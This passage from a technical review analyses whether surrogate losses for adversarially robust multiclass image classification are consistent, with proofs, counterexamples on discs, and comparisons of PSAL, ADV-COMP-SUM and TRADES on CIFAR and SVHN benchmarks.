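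The argument for realizable problems is sound. A gap is never larger than the lowest risk, so gap(T) = 0 if some classifier in H has zero robust error. The surrogate must also meet the condition in Awasthi and colleagues' 2021 theorem that some classifier in H attains the lowest ordinary surrogate risk of all measurable functions. Their proof shows that, if the lowest robust error is zero, a zero gap for the ordinary surrogate implies a zero gap for its supremum-based version.

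The extra condition matters even for the ρ-margin function. In the earlier example with linear scores and a weight vector of length 1, one direction classified both examples correctly under attack, with margins of 0.40 and 0.34. With ρ = 1, its max loss is 0.60. The horizontal direction has a lower max loss, 0.145, because it gives the common example a margin of 0.90, but it misclassifies the rare example and has a robust error of 0.05. With ρ = 0.3, both margins in the first direction exceed ρ, so its loss is zero and minimizing the loss no longer favors the horizontal direction.

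Awasthi and colleagues support the claim that real problems are realizable by noting that networks trained on the training and test images together can reach 100% accuracy under attack. Like the measured distances between classes, this evidence concerns a finite collection of images, not the distribution they were drawn from. It also concerns a particular radius, since the classes will overlap once γ is large enough.

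Mao and colleagues don't claim more than this for overlapping classes. In their 2023 paper, they warn against expecting H-consistency under attack for all distributions, citing their 2021 result on linear models. Frank and Niles-Weed make a stronger claim for this work, describing it as showing that the ρ-margin loss is H-consistent for typical function classes, but the theorem shows this only for distributions whose minimizability gaps vanish.

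### Why the max and constrained losses are still consistent

For the max and constrained losses, we can avoid the gaps. The following proof holds for all measurable classifiers, every distribution and any number of classes. It uses the ρ-margin function Φ_ρ, which equals 1 for margins at or below zero and 0 for margins of ρ or more.

1. **The loss is at least the adversarial zero-one loss.** Suppose the attack on an example with label y succeeds at a point x′. For the max loss, the margin of y at x′ is zero or negative, so the loss there is 1. For the constrained loss, some rival has the highest score at x′, possibly in a tie. Since the scores sum to zero, this score is at least zero, so that rival alone adds 1 to the loss. In both cases S(h) ≥ T(h).
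2. **Replace the scores of any classifier by one-label scores.** Given a classifier h, let a(x) be the label it predicts at x, with ties broken by a fixed rule. Define a new classifier g that predicts the same label. For the max loss, g gives a(x) the score ρ and every other label the score 0. For the constrained loss with n classes, it gives a(x) the score (n − 1)ρ and every other label −ρ, so the scores sum to zero.
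3. **Compute the loss of g.** At a point where g predicts the true label, the max loss is Φ_ρ(ρ) = 0, and in the constrained loss every rival contributes Φ_ρ(ρ) = 0. Where g predicts another label, the max loss is Φ_ρ(−ρ) = 1. In the constrained loss, the predicted label contributes 1 and the other rivals contribute 0, so the total is also 1.
4. **Compare the lowest risks.** If h is robust on an example, g predicts the true label throughout the ball and has zero loss. On every other example its loss is at most 1. Hence S(g) ≤ T(h). Since h was arbitrary, S⋆ ≤ T⋆, and the first step gives S⋆ ≥ T⋆, so the two are equal.

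Subtracting S⋆ = T⋆ from both sides of T(h) ≤ S(h) gives

T(h) − T⋆ ≤ S(h) − S⋆.

Therefore, if a classifier's max or constrained loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, its robust error is also within 0.02 of the minimum robust error, however much the classes overlap. The proof works whether or not ties count as errors.

The gaps in the published bounds cancel over all measurable classifiers. In that case, K is 1 for both losses, and the lowest losses at each input, s⋆(x) and t⋆(x), are equal. Since S⋆ = T⋆ as well, the two gaps are equal. On the three discs with γ = 1, for example, both gaps are 0.60, so after perfect training the bound on the excess error is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The theorem therefore implies consistency here, but only together with the fact that S⋆ = T⋆.

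Frank and Niles-Weed proved the two-class case in 2023, with the same inequality and constant of 1. They also start from the fact that the ρ-margin loss is at least the zero-one loss. They then use duality to show that the lowest risks are equal. Both equal the largest ordinary risk that a fixed attack can produce, and for two classes the ρ-margin function and the zero-one loss have the same lowest risk at every attacked input. This argument fails for more than two classes, as the three discs show, but replacing the scores directly avoids the problem.

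The result does not extend to every restricted set of classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021 that for linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, no continuous, non-increasing function of the margin gives a supremum-based loss that is consistent for every distribution. Their proof puts the data on a disc, labels each input by a linear rule and then flips some labels, with probabilities chosen so that the original rule remains the best linear classifier under attack but minimising the surrogate leads to a very different one. This does not contradict the first result, because one-label scores jump between values and a linear classifier cannot produce them. For the max loss, the scaling argument of the previous section covers some of the cases between these two results, namely continuous classifiers whose scores we may multiply by any positive number.

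### Four discs on which the sum loss fails

Step 3 does not work for sum and comp-sum losses. If a classifier gives every label except the predicted one the same score, those labels are tied with one another, and every tie adds 1 to the sum loss. The classifier therefore has to rank them, and the ranking can add more to the loss than the mistakes that matter.

In this example, γ = 1, and cats, dogs and foxes occupy three discs of radius 0.04 whose centres form an equilateral triangle with side 1.9. Each class makes up 24% of the data. A fourth class, owls, makes up the remaining 28% and occupies a disc of the same size at the centre of the triangle. The discs don't overlap, so the input determines the label.

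Any two images from different classes are less than 2 apart, so their balls overlap. A classifier can therefore be robust on images of only one class. Choosing owls gives the lowest robust error, 0.72. To reach it, the classifier must score "owl" highest throughout the ball around every owl image, except for a set of owl images with probability zero.

The midpoint of each side is within 0.99 of every image in the discs at both ends of that side, and within 0.59 of every owl, so the adversary can move any image of these three classes there. Of the three labels, the one ranked second there has at least one other label tied with or above it, and the one ranked third has at least two. Every image of the second-ranked class therefore has a sum loss of at least 1, and every image of the third-ranked class has a sum loss of at least 2.

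**"Owl" is first at all three midpoints.** At each midpoint, one of the two corner classes comes third. No corner class belongs to all three sides, so at least two different classes come third somewhere. Their loss is at least 2, and the remaining corner class has a loss of at least 1 because "owl" is ahead of it. The total is at least

0.24 · (2 + 2 + 1) = 1.20.

**"Owl" is third at one or more midpoints.** The owls then have a loss of at least 2. At each midpoint, one corner class is behind the other, and again this must happen to at least two different classes. The total is at least

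0.28 · 2 + 0.24 · (1 + 1) = 1.04.

**"Owl" is never third but is second at least once.** Two corner classes still come third somewhere, and the owls have a loss of at least 1, so the total is at least 0.24 · 4 + 0.28 = 1.24.

A simple rule attains 1.04. At each point, it ranks the labels whose images can reach that point in the order cat, dog, fox, owl, puts the other labels below them, and keeps all scores ρ apart. Cats have no loss. No point is within reach of all three corner classes, so dogs and foxes never have more than one label ranked above theirs, and their loss is 1. Owls have at most two, so their loss is 2. Moving "owl" to the front of the ranking gives a classifier with a loss of exactly 1.20.

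| Classifier | Robust error | Sum loss | Comp-sum loss, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Owl" ranked first | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.694 |
| "Cat" ranked first, "owl" last | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.640 |

For τ = 1, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 with one rival ahead and log 3 = 1.099 with two. Ranking "owl" first gives an expected loss of 0.24 · (0.693 + 2 · 1.099) = 0.694, and ranking it last gives 0.24 · 2 · 0.693 + 0.28 · 1.099 = 0.640. In the remaining case, where "owl" is second, the expected loss is at least 0.721.

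Every classifier with a sum loss below 1.20 must put "owl" third at some midpoint. It then fails on all owls and on all images of two corner classes, so its robust error is at least 0.76. Training that drives the sum loss to its minimum on the four discs will therefore always miss the lowest robust error. Adversarial cross-entropy failed less completely on the two-class ball, where some sequences of classifiers approached the minimum loss without becoming robust but others did well.

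The calculation assumes only that the function is 1 up to zero, 0 from ρ onwards, and never negative, so changing ρ or smoothing the slope between 0 and ρ doesn't help. The example is consistent with the theorem for the sum loss because the gaps are large. After perfect training, that bound limits the robust error to 1.04, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For τ = 1, the corrected comp-sum bound limits it to 0.640/0.693 = 0.92. The printed bound multiplies by 0.693 instead of dividing, which would limit the error to 0.44. No classifier has a robust error below 0.72, so the four discs are another counterexample to the printed constant. For the max loss, the limit is 0.72, the lowest possible value.

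### The price of third place

The adversarial zero-one loss charges an example once if any rival catches up. The sum loss charges again for each further rival. On the four discs we can separate the two charges:

| Classifier | Share with at least one rival ahead | Share with a second rival ahead | Sum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Owl" ranked first | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| "Cat" ranked first, "owl" last | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.04 |

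Only the first penalty concerns robustness. If the owl class is ranked first, the three corner classes fill second and third place in pairs, so two of them must be ranked third somewhere. If the owl class is ranked third everywhere, it is the only class penalized for third place. Ranking it third lowers the second penalty by 0.20 and raises the first by only 0.04.

At a single input, the two penalties do not conflict, because ranking the labels by their probabilities minimises both. The proofs of the published bounds rely on this fact. The conflict arises in the adversarial setting because an image's penalties depend on the worst rank its class receives anywhere in its perturbation ball. Once the class ranks third at one point in the ball, ranking it third at other points adds no penalty.

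Comp-sum losses with a larger τ penalize the second rival less, so the failure is rarer but still possible. Let the owls have weight w and each of the three corner classes have weight c = (1 − w)/3. The owls are the best class to protect when w is above 0.25, or equivalently when w/c is above 1, but minimizing the loss sacrifices them when w/c is below 2 − Φ^τ(1)/Φ^τ(2). This threshold is above 1 for every τ because Φ^τ(2) is larger than Φ^τ(1), so there is always a range of weights for which minimizing the loss protects the wrong class.

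| τ | Loss with "owl" first, w = 0.28 | Loss with "owl" last, w = 0.28 | Wrong choice for w between | Excess error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum loss) | 1.200 | 1.040 | 0.25 and 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.25 and 0.325 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.25 and 0.313 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.25 and 0.294 | 0.059 |

Three classes are enough for a failure if one of them occupies two places. In an example without the owls, dogs and foxes each make up 30% of the data at their corners. Cats make up 30% at the third corner and another 10% on a disc at the midpoint between the dogs and the foxes. Always predicting "cat" gives the lowest robust error, 0.60. But if "cat" is first at that midpoint, either the dogs or the foxes come third, so the sum loss is at least 0.30 · (2 + 1) = 0.90. Ranking the labels within reach in the order dog, fox, cat gives a loss of 0.30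 for the foxes, 0.30 for the cats at the corner and 0.20 for the cats at the midpoint. The total is lower, at 0.80, but the robust error is higher, at 0.70. With τ = 1 the corresponding losses are 0.538 and 0.526, so the comp-sum loss is also lower for the ranking with the higher robust error.

### When the failure is limited

With two classes, there is only one incorrect class, so the sum loss equals the max loss. A comp-sum loss is then an increasing function of the max loss and equals Φ^τ(1) when the attack succeeds, so the proof above still applies.

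The same is true with more classes if no point is within γ of images from three of them. At every point, we can keep the predicted label first, put the other label within reach second and rank all the rest below. An example on which the classifier fails then has exactly one rival ahead at worst. The lowest surrogate risk is therefore Φ^τ(1) · T⋆, and

T(h) − T⋆ ≤ ( S(h) − S⋆ ) / Φ^τ(1).

The three discs without owls satisfy this condition at γ = 1, so the sum loss leads to the lowest robust error there, while adversarial cross-entropy does not. Three-way conflicts like those Dai and colleagues counted among CIFAR-10 images make this failure possible, but many arrangements with such conflicts don't cause it.

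If overlap affects only a small part of the data, it can do only limited damage. Suppose there are ten classes and some classifier has a robust error of ε. If we rank its predicted label first at every point and space all scores ρ apart, the surrogate loss is zero wherever the classifier is robust. Elsewhere, at most nine other labels score above the correct one, so the sum loss is at most 9 and the comp-sum loss with τ = 1 is at most log 10. The lowest surrogate risk is therefore at most 9ε for the sum loss and ε log 10 for the comp-sum loss. Since T(h) ≤ K · S(h), perfect training gives a robust error of at most 9ε for the sum loss and ε log 10/log 2 ≈ 3.3ε for the comp-sum loss.

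| Lowest robust error ε | Max or constrained loss | Comp-sum loss, τ = 1 | Sum loss | Adversarial cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.3% | 9% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 90% | 79% |

The entries are upper bounds on the robust error after perfect training over all measurable classifiers, and the first three losses use the ρ-margin function. The bound for cross-entropy comes from the earlier calculation for nearly realizable problems. Its ratio to ε goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, while the other ratios stay fixed. With 100 classes, the factor rises to 6.6 for the comp-sum loss and to 99 for the sum loss.

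## Do losses built from these bounds train more robust networks?

In 2023, Awasthi et al. and Mao et al. turned the ρ-margin bounds into two training methods, PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM. Networks trained with these methods were slightly more robust than those trained with TRADES, the leading alternative to adversarial cross-entropy at the time. The bounds probably don't explain the improvement, because both methods minimise convex approximations that lose most of the proved guarantee.

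### From the ρ-margin loss to a trainable one

The ρ-margin function Φ_ρ has no gradient where it is flat, so both methods minimise a smoother upper bound on the ρ-margin loss. For an example (x, y) with n classes, let D(x) be the list of leads h(x, y) − h(x, y′) over the n − 1 other labels y′. The derivation for the sum loss has three steps.

1. **Split the loss.** The loss at the worst point of the ball equals the loss at x plus the increase between x and that point.
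2. **Bound the increase.** The slope of Φ_ρ is at most 1/ρ, so a lead that changes by d changes its term by at most |d|/ρ. Adding up the rivals and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √(n − 1)/ρ times the Euclidean length of D(x′) − D(x).
3. **Replace Φ_ρ at x by a convex function Φ above it.** Awasthi and colleagues use log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)) and e^(−t/ρ).

For every ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ, the adversarial sum loss is then at most

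Σ Φ( h(x, y) − h(x, y′) ) + ν · sup { ‖D(x′) − D(x)‖₂ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ }.

This is the smooth adversarial sum loss. Its first term is an ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, and the second penalises changes in the network's scores within the ball. PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss) minimises the average of this loss over the training images, plus weight decay.

ADV-COMP-SUM keeps the penalty and changes the first term to Φ^τ( Σ e^(−(h(x, y) − h(x, y′))/ρ) ). The same derivation works because the slope of Φ^τ is at most 1. With τ = ρ = 1, the first term is plain cross-entropy on the unperturbed image.

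The training loop resembles standard adversarial training, except that the attack looks for the point x′ in the ball where the leads differ most from those at x, rather than for a mistake. The attack starts from a random point in the ball and takes ten projected gradient steps. Each iteration then updates the network with a gradient step on the sum of the two terms. The penalty also applies when a perturbation increases the true label's lead.

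Awasthi and colleagues also derive smooth versions of the max and constrained losses but do not pursue them, because the max loss is not differentiable where the highest-scoring incorrect classes tie, and the constrained loss requires scores that sum to zero, which does not fit the usual softmax output. Neither objection seems decisive, since ReLU networks also have points where they are not differentiable, and subtracting the mean score from every score makes the sum zero without changing the softmax probabilities. The choice of loss matters in theory because, over all measurable classifiers, the max and constrained ρ-margin losses are consistent for every distribution, while the sum and comp-sum versions are not.

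### A bound that compares two different losses

Since the smooth loss is at least as large as the adversarial ρ-margin loss, it inherits a bound. Write S_smooth for the smooth risk and S for the risk of the adversarial sum loss with Φ_ρ. The corollary of Awasthi and colleagues is

T(h) − T⋆ ≤ S_smooth(h) − S⋆ + gap(S) − gap(T).

For ADV-COMP-SUM, the corrected corollary divides S_smooth(h) − S⋆ + gap(S) by Φ^τ(1).

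The right-hand side subtracts S⋆, the lowest risk of the ρ-margin loss, from S_smooth(h), the risk of a different loss. Even perfect training only brings S_smooth(h) down to its own minimum, which may be well above S⋆. Suppose all the data lie at one input where two labels are equally likely. With Φ(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)), the smooth risk cannot fall below 1, but S⋆ is ½. Both gaps are zero, so the bound still allows an excess error of ½ after perfect training.

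The right-hand side can approach zero if images of different classes are more than 2γ apart and the network can keep its scores constant over every ball. The penalty then vanishes, and the first term goes to zero as the true label's lead grows. Adversarial cross-entropy requires less in the realizable case, where multiplying the scores of any continuous robust classifier by a growing constant drives the loss to zero. Here the multiplication also increases any nonzero penalty.

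When classes overlap, the convex first term causes the same failure as in adversarial cross-entropy. In the two-class shared ball, the input carries no information about the label, so by convexity the first term averages at least Φ(0) = 1. A linear classifier with a small slope s has a first term close to 1 and a penalty proportional to s, so its smooth risk tends to the minimum as s goes to zero. But its robust error is 1 for every positive s, although ½ is achievable. The example extends to more classes if we give the unused labels very low scores, as in the argument for cross-entropy. The same sequence is also a counterexample for ADV-COMP-SUM with τ from 0 to 2, so neither training loss is consistent in general.

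The experiments also used smaller values of ν than the corollary's derivation requires. With ten classes and ρ = 1, both methods used ν = 1, but the derivation requires ν ≥ 3. On CIFAR-100, PSAL used ρ= 0.3 and ν = 6, but the derivation requires ν to be at least about 33. The main text of Awasthi and colleagues' paper states only the condition ν ≥ 1/ρ, which is enough for two classes. The factor √(n − 1) appears in the appendix.

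PSAL also replaces the length in the penalty with its square. Awasthi and colleagues justify this with an equivalence between penalties and constraints, but limiting the average change over many images is not the same as limiting the average squared change.

For example, suppose the true label's score is 0.5 higher than each of the other nine labels' scores at x and equal to all of them at the worst point x′. With ρ = 1, the adversarial ρ-margin loss is 9. The smooth loss is 10.7 with ν = 3, but with ν = 1 it is only 7.7, or 8.4 if the length is squared. Both ν = 1 values are below 9, so they are not upper bounds on the adversarial loss.

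A weaker guarantee still holds. With PSAL's CIFAR-10 settings, the training loss is at least 0.89 whenever an attack succeeds, because either another label already scores at least as high as the true label at x, or the gap between their scores must close within the ball, which adds to the penalty. The robust error is therefore at most 1.12 times the PSAL risk. Like the inequality with log 2 for adversarial cross-entropy, this bound is informative only when the risk is small.

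### TRADES and its two counterexamples

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. As *SORA* (2026) summarises it, the method minimises

cross-entropy at x + β · max { KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ },

where p(x) is the list of softmax probabilities at x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the balance between accuracy on unperturbed images and stability. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is β = 6.

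With τ = ρ = 1, ADV-COMP-SUM has the same first term as TRADES and differs only in how it measures the change caused by an attack. If an attack cuts the true label's lead over a single rival from 10 to 8, the divergence in TRADES is only about 0.0002, because the true label's probability is nearly 1 both before and after the attack. The penalty in ADV-COMP-SUM measures the full change of 2.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that the original theory of TRADES covers only two classes and all measurable classifiers, and that the multiclass version is a heuristic extension. They then prove two negative theorems about the two-class form,

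log(1 + e^(−y h(x))) + sup { log(1 + e^(−h(x)h(x′)/λ)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ },

where y is 1 or −1 and h(x) is a single score. In both theorems, the classifiers are linear, h(x) = w·x, with w of length exactly 1, and γ = 0.1.

One realizable problem has two positive points, a common one at (0.994, −0.109) and a rare one at (0, −0.109). Their mirror images through the origin are negative. If w points straight down, all four points have a margin of 0.009 under attack, so the robust error is zero. To protect the rare points, w must point at least 67° below the horizontal axis. TRADES instead favours a direction close to the common point, where that point's score is largest.

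In the published proof, the share of common points approaches 100%, but a direct calculation shows that 90% is enough. At 90%, the minimiser leaves the rare points unprotected for every λ and has a robust error of 0.10.

The smooth loss with the ρ-margin function itself as its first term succeeds on this data if ρ = 0.109. The penalty is the same for every w of length 1, so only the first term matters, and it is zero only when w points straight down. But this success depends on the details:

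- With ρ = 1, the minimiser points about 7° below the axis and fails on the rare points, as TRADES does.
- If w may also be shorter than 1, the penalty rewards short vectors. For every ρ, the minimiser again fails on the rare points.
- The corollary plays no part in the success. Its right-hand side cannot fall below the penalty, which is 0.92, although the robust error is zero.

The failure of TRADES also depends on the fixed length of w. If w can be arbitrarily long, pointing it straight down and lengthening it drives the TRADES risk to zero. Since one of the two terms in the TRADES loss is at least log 2 whenever an attack succeeds, the robust error must then also go to zero for any sequence that minimises the risk.

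In one non-realizable problem, the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit circle. Labels are positive in the right half, negative in the lower left quarter, and equally likely to be either in the upper left quarter. The lowest robust error is 0.173, which occurs when w points 5.7° above the horizontal axis. TRADES has its minimum at 18.4° for every λ, where the robust error is 0.208. The smooth loss with the ρ-margin function and ρ = 0.3 has its minimum at exactly 5.7°, where the robust error is lowest.

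That value of ρ is again special, because the sine of the best angle is ρ/3 for small ρ, and 0.3/3 happens to equal γ. With ρ = 1, the smooth loss selects 18.4°, the same direction as TRADES. More importantly, PSAL did not use the ρ-margin function for training. On CIFAR-10 it used log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)), whose minimum in the circle example is at 18.4° for every ρ. So although the theorems prove that TRADES is not consistent, PSAL's own training loss fails in the same way on the second example.

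### The 2023 experiments

Both papers compare their method with a strong implementation of TRADES from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). They use WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width, so WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as a standard residual network. The adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255, and no method uses extra training images.

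The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly without an attack and under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. ADV-COMP-SUM used τ = 0.4, and Mao and colleagues report similar results for other common values, including τ = 1.

| Dataset and network | TRADES: clean / AutoAttack | PSAL: clean / AutoAttack | ADV-COMP-SUM: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 55.19 | 86.07 / 55.66 | 84.50 / 55.79 |
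| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 56.70 | 86.71 / 57.13 | 85.59 / 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.05 | 86.63 / 57.46 | 86.16 / 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 29.93 | 62.25 / 30.63 | 63.10 / 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 57.84 | 94.31 / 58.08 | 93.98 / 58.13 |

Both methods beat TRADES in every row and on both measures, but the gains in robust accuracy are small. On CIFAR-10 they are 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points for PSAL and 0.6 to 0.7 for ADV-COMP-SUM, or about 40 to 70 of the 10,000 test images. These gains are probably not due to chance alone, since the standard deviations between runs are 0.06 to 0.23 points. The SVHN gains of 0.24 and 0.29 points are less certain, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.16. PSAL's improvement on unperturbed images is clearer, at 1.3 to 1.7 points throughout.

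PSAL's lead over TRADES is larger under a weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 2.7 points under 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the margin and by 0.7 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the leads are 2.1 and 0.2 points. So part of the apparent robustness comes from images on which the weaker attack fails to find a perturbation that causes an error.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES itself can make networks look more robust than they are in multiclass tasks. The paper attributes this to the similarity between TRADES and logit pairing, an abandoned defence that pulls the scores of clean and attacked images together. The penalty in PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM is even closer to logit pairing, because it acts directly on the scores. AutoAttack's figures are more trustworthy because it includes an attack that uses no gradients, but neither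 the PSAL paper nor the ADV-COMP-SUM paper includes an attack designed specifically for its own loss.

The training conditions were not fully matched either. PSAL used 800 training epochs and ADV-COMP-SUM used 400, but both papers report identical TRADES figures, so at least one method trained for a different number of epochs than its baseline. PSAL also used a different convex function and different values of ρ and ν on CIFAR-100 than on the other datasets, while TRADES kept the settings of Gowal and colleagues.

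### The missing cross-entropy run

Neither paper trains a network with adversarial cross-entropy under the same conditions. Both list one result for it, a WRN-34-20 by Rice and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 53.42%, but that network was trained with an older recipe. The experiments therefore cannot show how much less robust a network is when its training loss lacks a general consistency guarantee.

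Gowal and colleagues compared adversarial cross-entropy and TRADES under matched conditions in 2020. With WRN-28-10, early stopping and only the CIFAR-10 training images, adversarial cross-entropy reached a robust accuracy of 50.80% and TRADES reached 51.91%. When they increased the radius of the training attack from 8/255 to 9.6/255, adversarial cross-entropy reached 51.81%, almost closing the gap.

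The next table compares these changes. All figures are for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and the final tests used attacks of nearly equal strength.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy to TRADES | 50.80 | 51.91 | 1.1 |
| Larger training radius, adversarial cross-entropy | 50.80 | 51.81 | 1.0 |
| 500,000 extra images, adversarial cross-entropy | 50.80 | 58.41 | 7.6 |
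| Newer training recipe, TRADES | 51.91 | 55.19 | 3.3 |
| TRADES to PSAL, newer recipe | 55.19 | 55.66 | 0.5 |
| TRADES to ADV-COMP-SUM, newer recipe | 55.19 | 55.79 | 0.6 |

The newer recipe includes smooth activation functions and averaging of the network's weights during training. It improved TRADES more than five times as much as switching to either new loss did. The gains of 1.1 and 0.6 points add up to a 1.7-point advantage for ADV-COMP-SUM over adversarial cross-entropy only if the newer recipe helps both losses equally, which no published comparison has checked.

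Even a matched run would not isolate consistency as the cause. PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM also differ from adversarial cross-entropy in that they compute the main loss on the unperturbed image, penalise changes in the scores separately, and search for the perturbation that changes the scores most instead of the one with the highest loss. TRADES does the same with probabilities in place of scores, and it also beats adversarial cross-entropy despite having no consistency guarantee. Neither paper tests the ρ-margin bounds, which would require training with a loss close to the ρ-margin function, with ν large enough for the corollary, and comparing it with its convex replacement.

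The choice of attack during training can matter as much as the loss. When Gowal and colleagues kept cross-entropy as the training loss but used the margin to generate the training attacks, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.79%, though it rose when measured with a weaker test attack. Robey and colleagues' margin-based method, which runs a separate attack for each wrong label, showed no such drop.

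### Records since 2023

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks now do far better, but they do not use either of these losses. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists for a radius of 8/255. The best one classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. The newest of the 98 dates from 2024, so the record did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

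That network was built in two steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with the TRADES loss and β = 5. Their best network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached about 74%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then improved the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28% without a new loss. Their method adds operations that suppress small variations of a trained network's internal features around their means, which weakens the effect of perturbations. It also raised the records on CIFAR-100, from 42.67% to 44.78%, and on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%.

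*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, but its ranking omits MeanSparse. In either ranking, the leading network's weights were trained with TRADES, a loss that has been proved inconsistent. That network beats the best one in the 2023 experiments by more than 17 points, mainly because of more data and computation, with 1.6 points coming from post-processing.

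Scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with slightly over 10²¹ for their best network. In a small study, people also gave only about 90% of the attacked images their original label, because some no longer looked like their original class.

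This result gives some reason to doubt the assumption that image classification is realizable. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of one class into a plausible picture of another, the true classes may overlap, even though the measured distances between CIFAR-10 images were large enough to suggest that a perfectly robust classifier could exist at this radius. The evidence is indirect, because an image that fools people may not be one that the data distribution would produce.

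No one appears to have published an independent test of PSAL or ADV-COMP-SUM. Zhong's 2025 thesis reprints the ADV-COMP-SUM results without new experiments. It is therefore unknown whether either loss would keep its small advantage over TRADES when training uses hundreds of millions of synthetic images.
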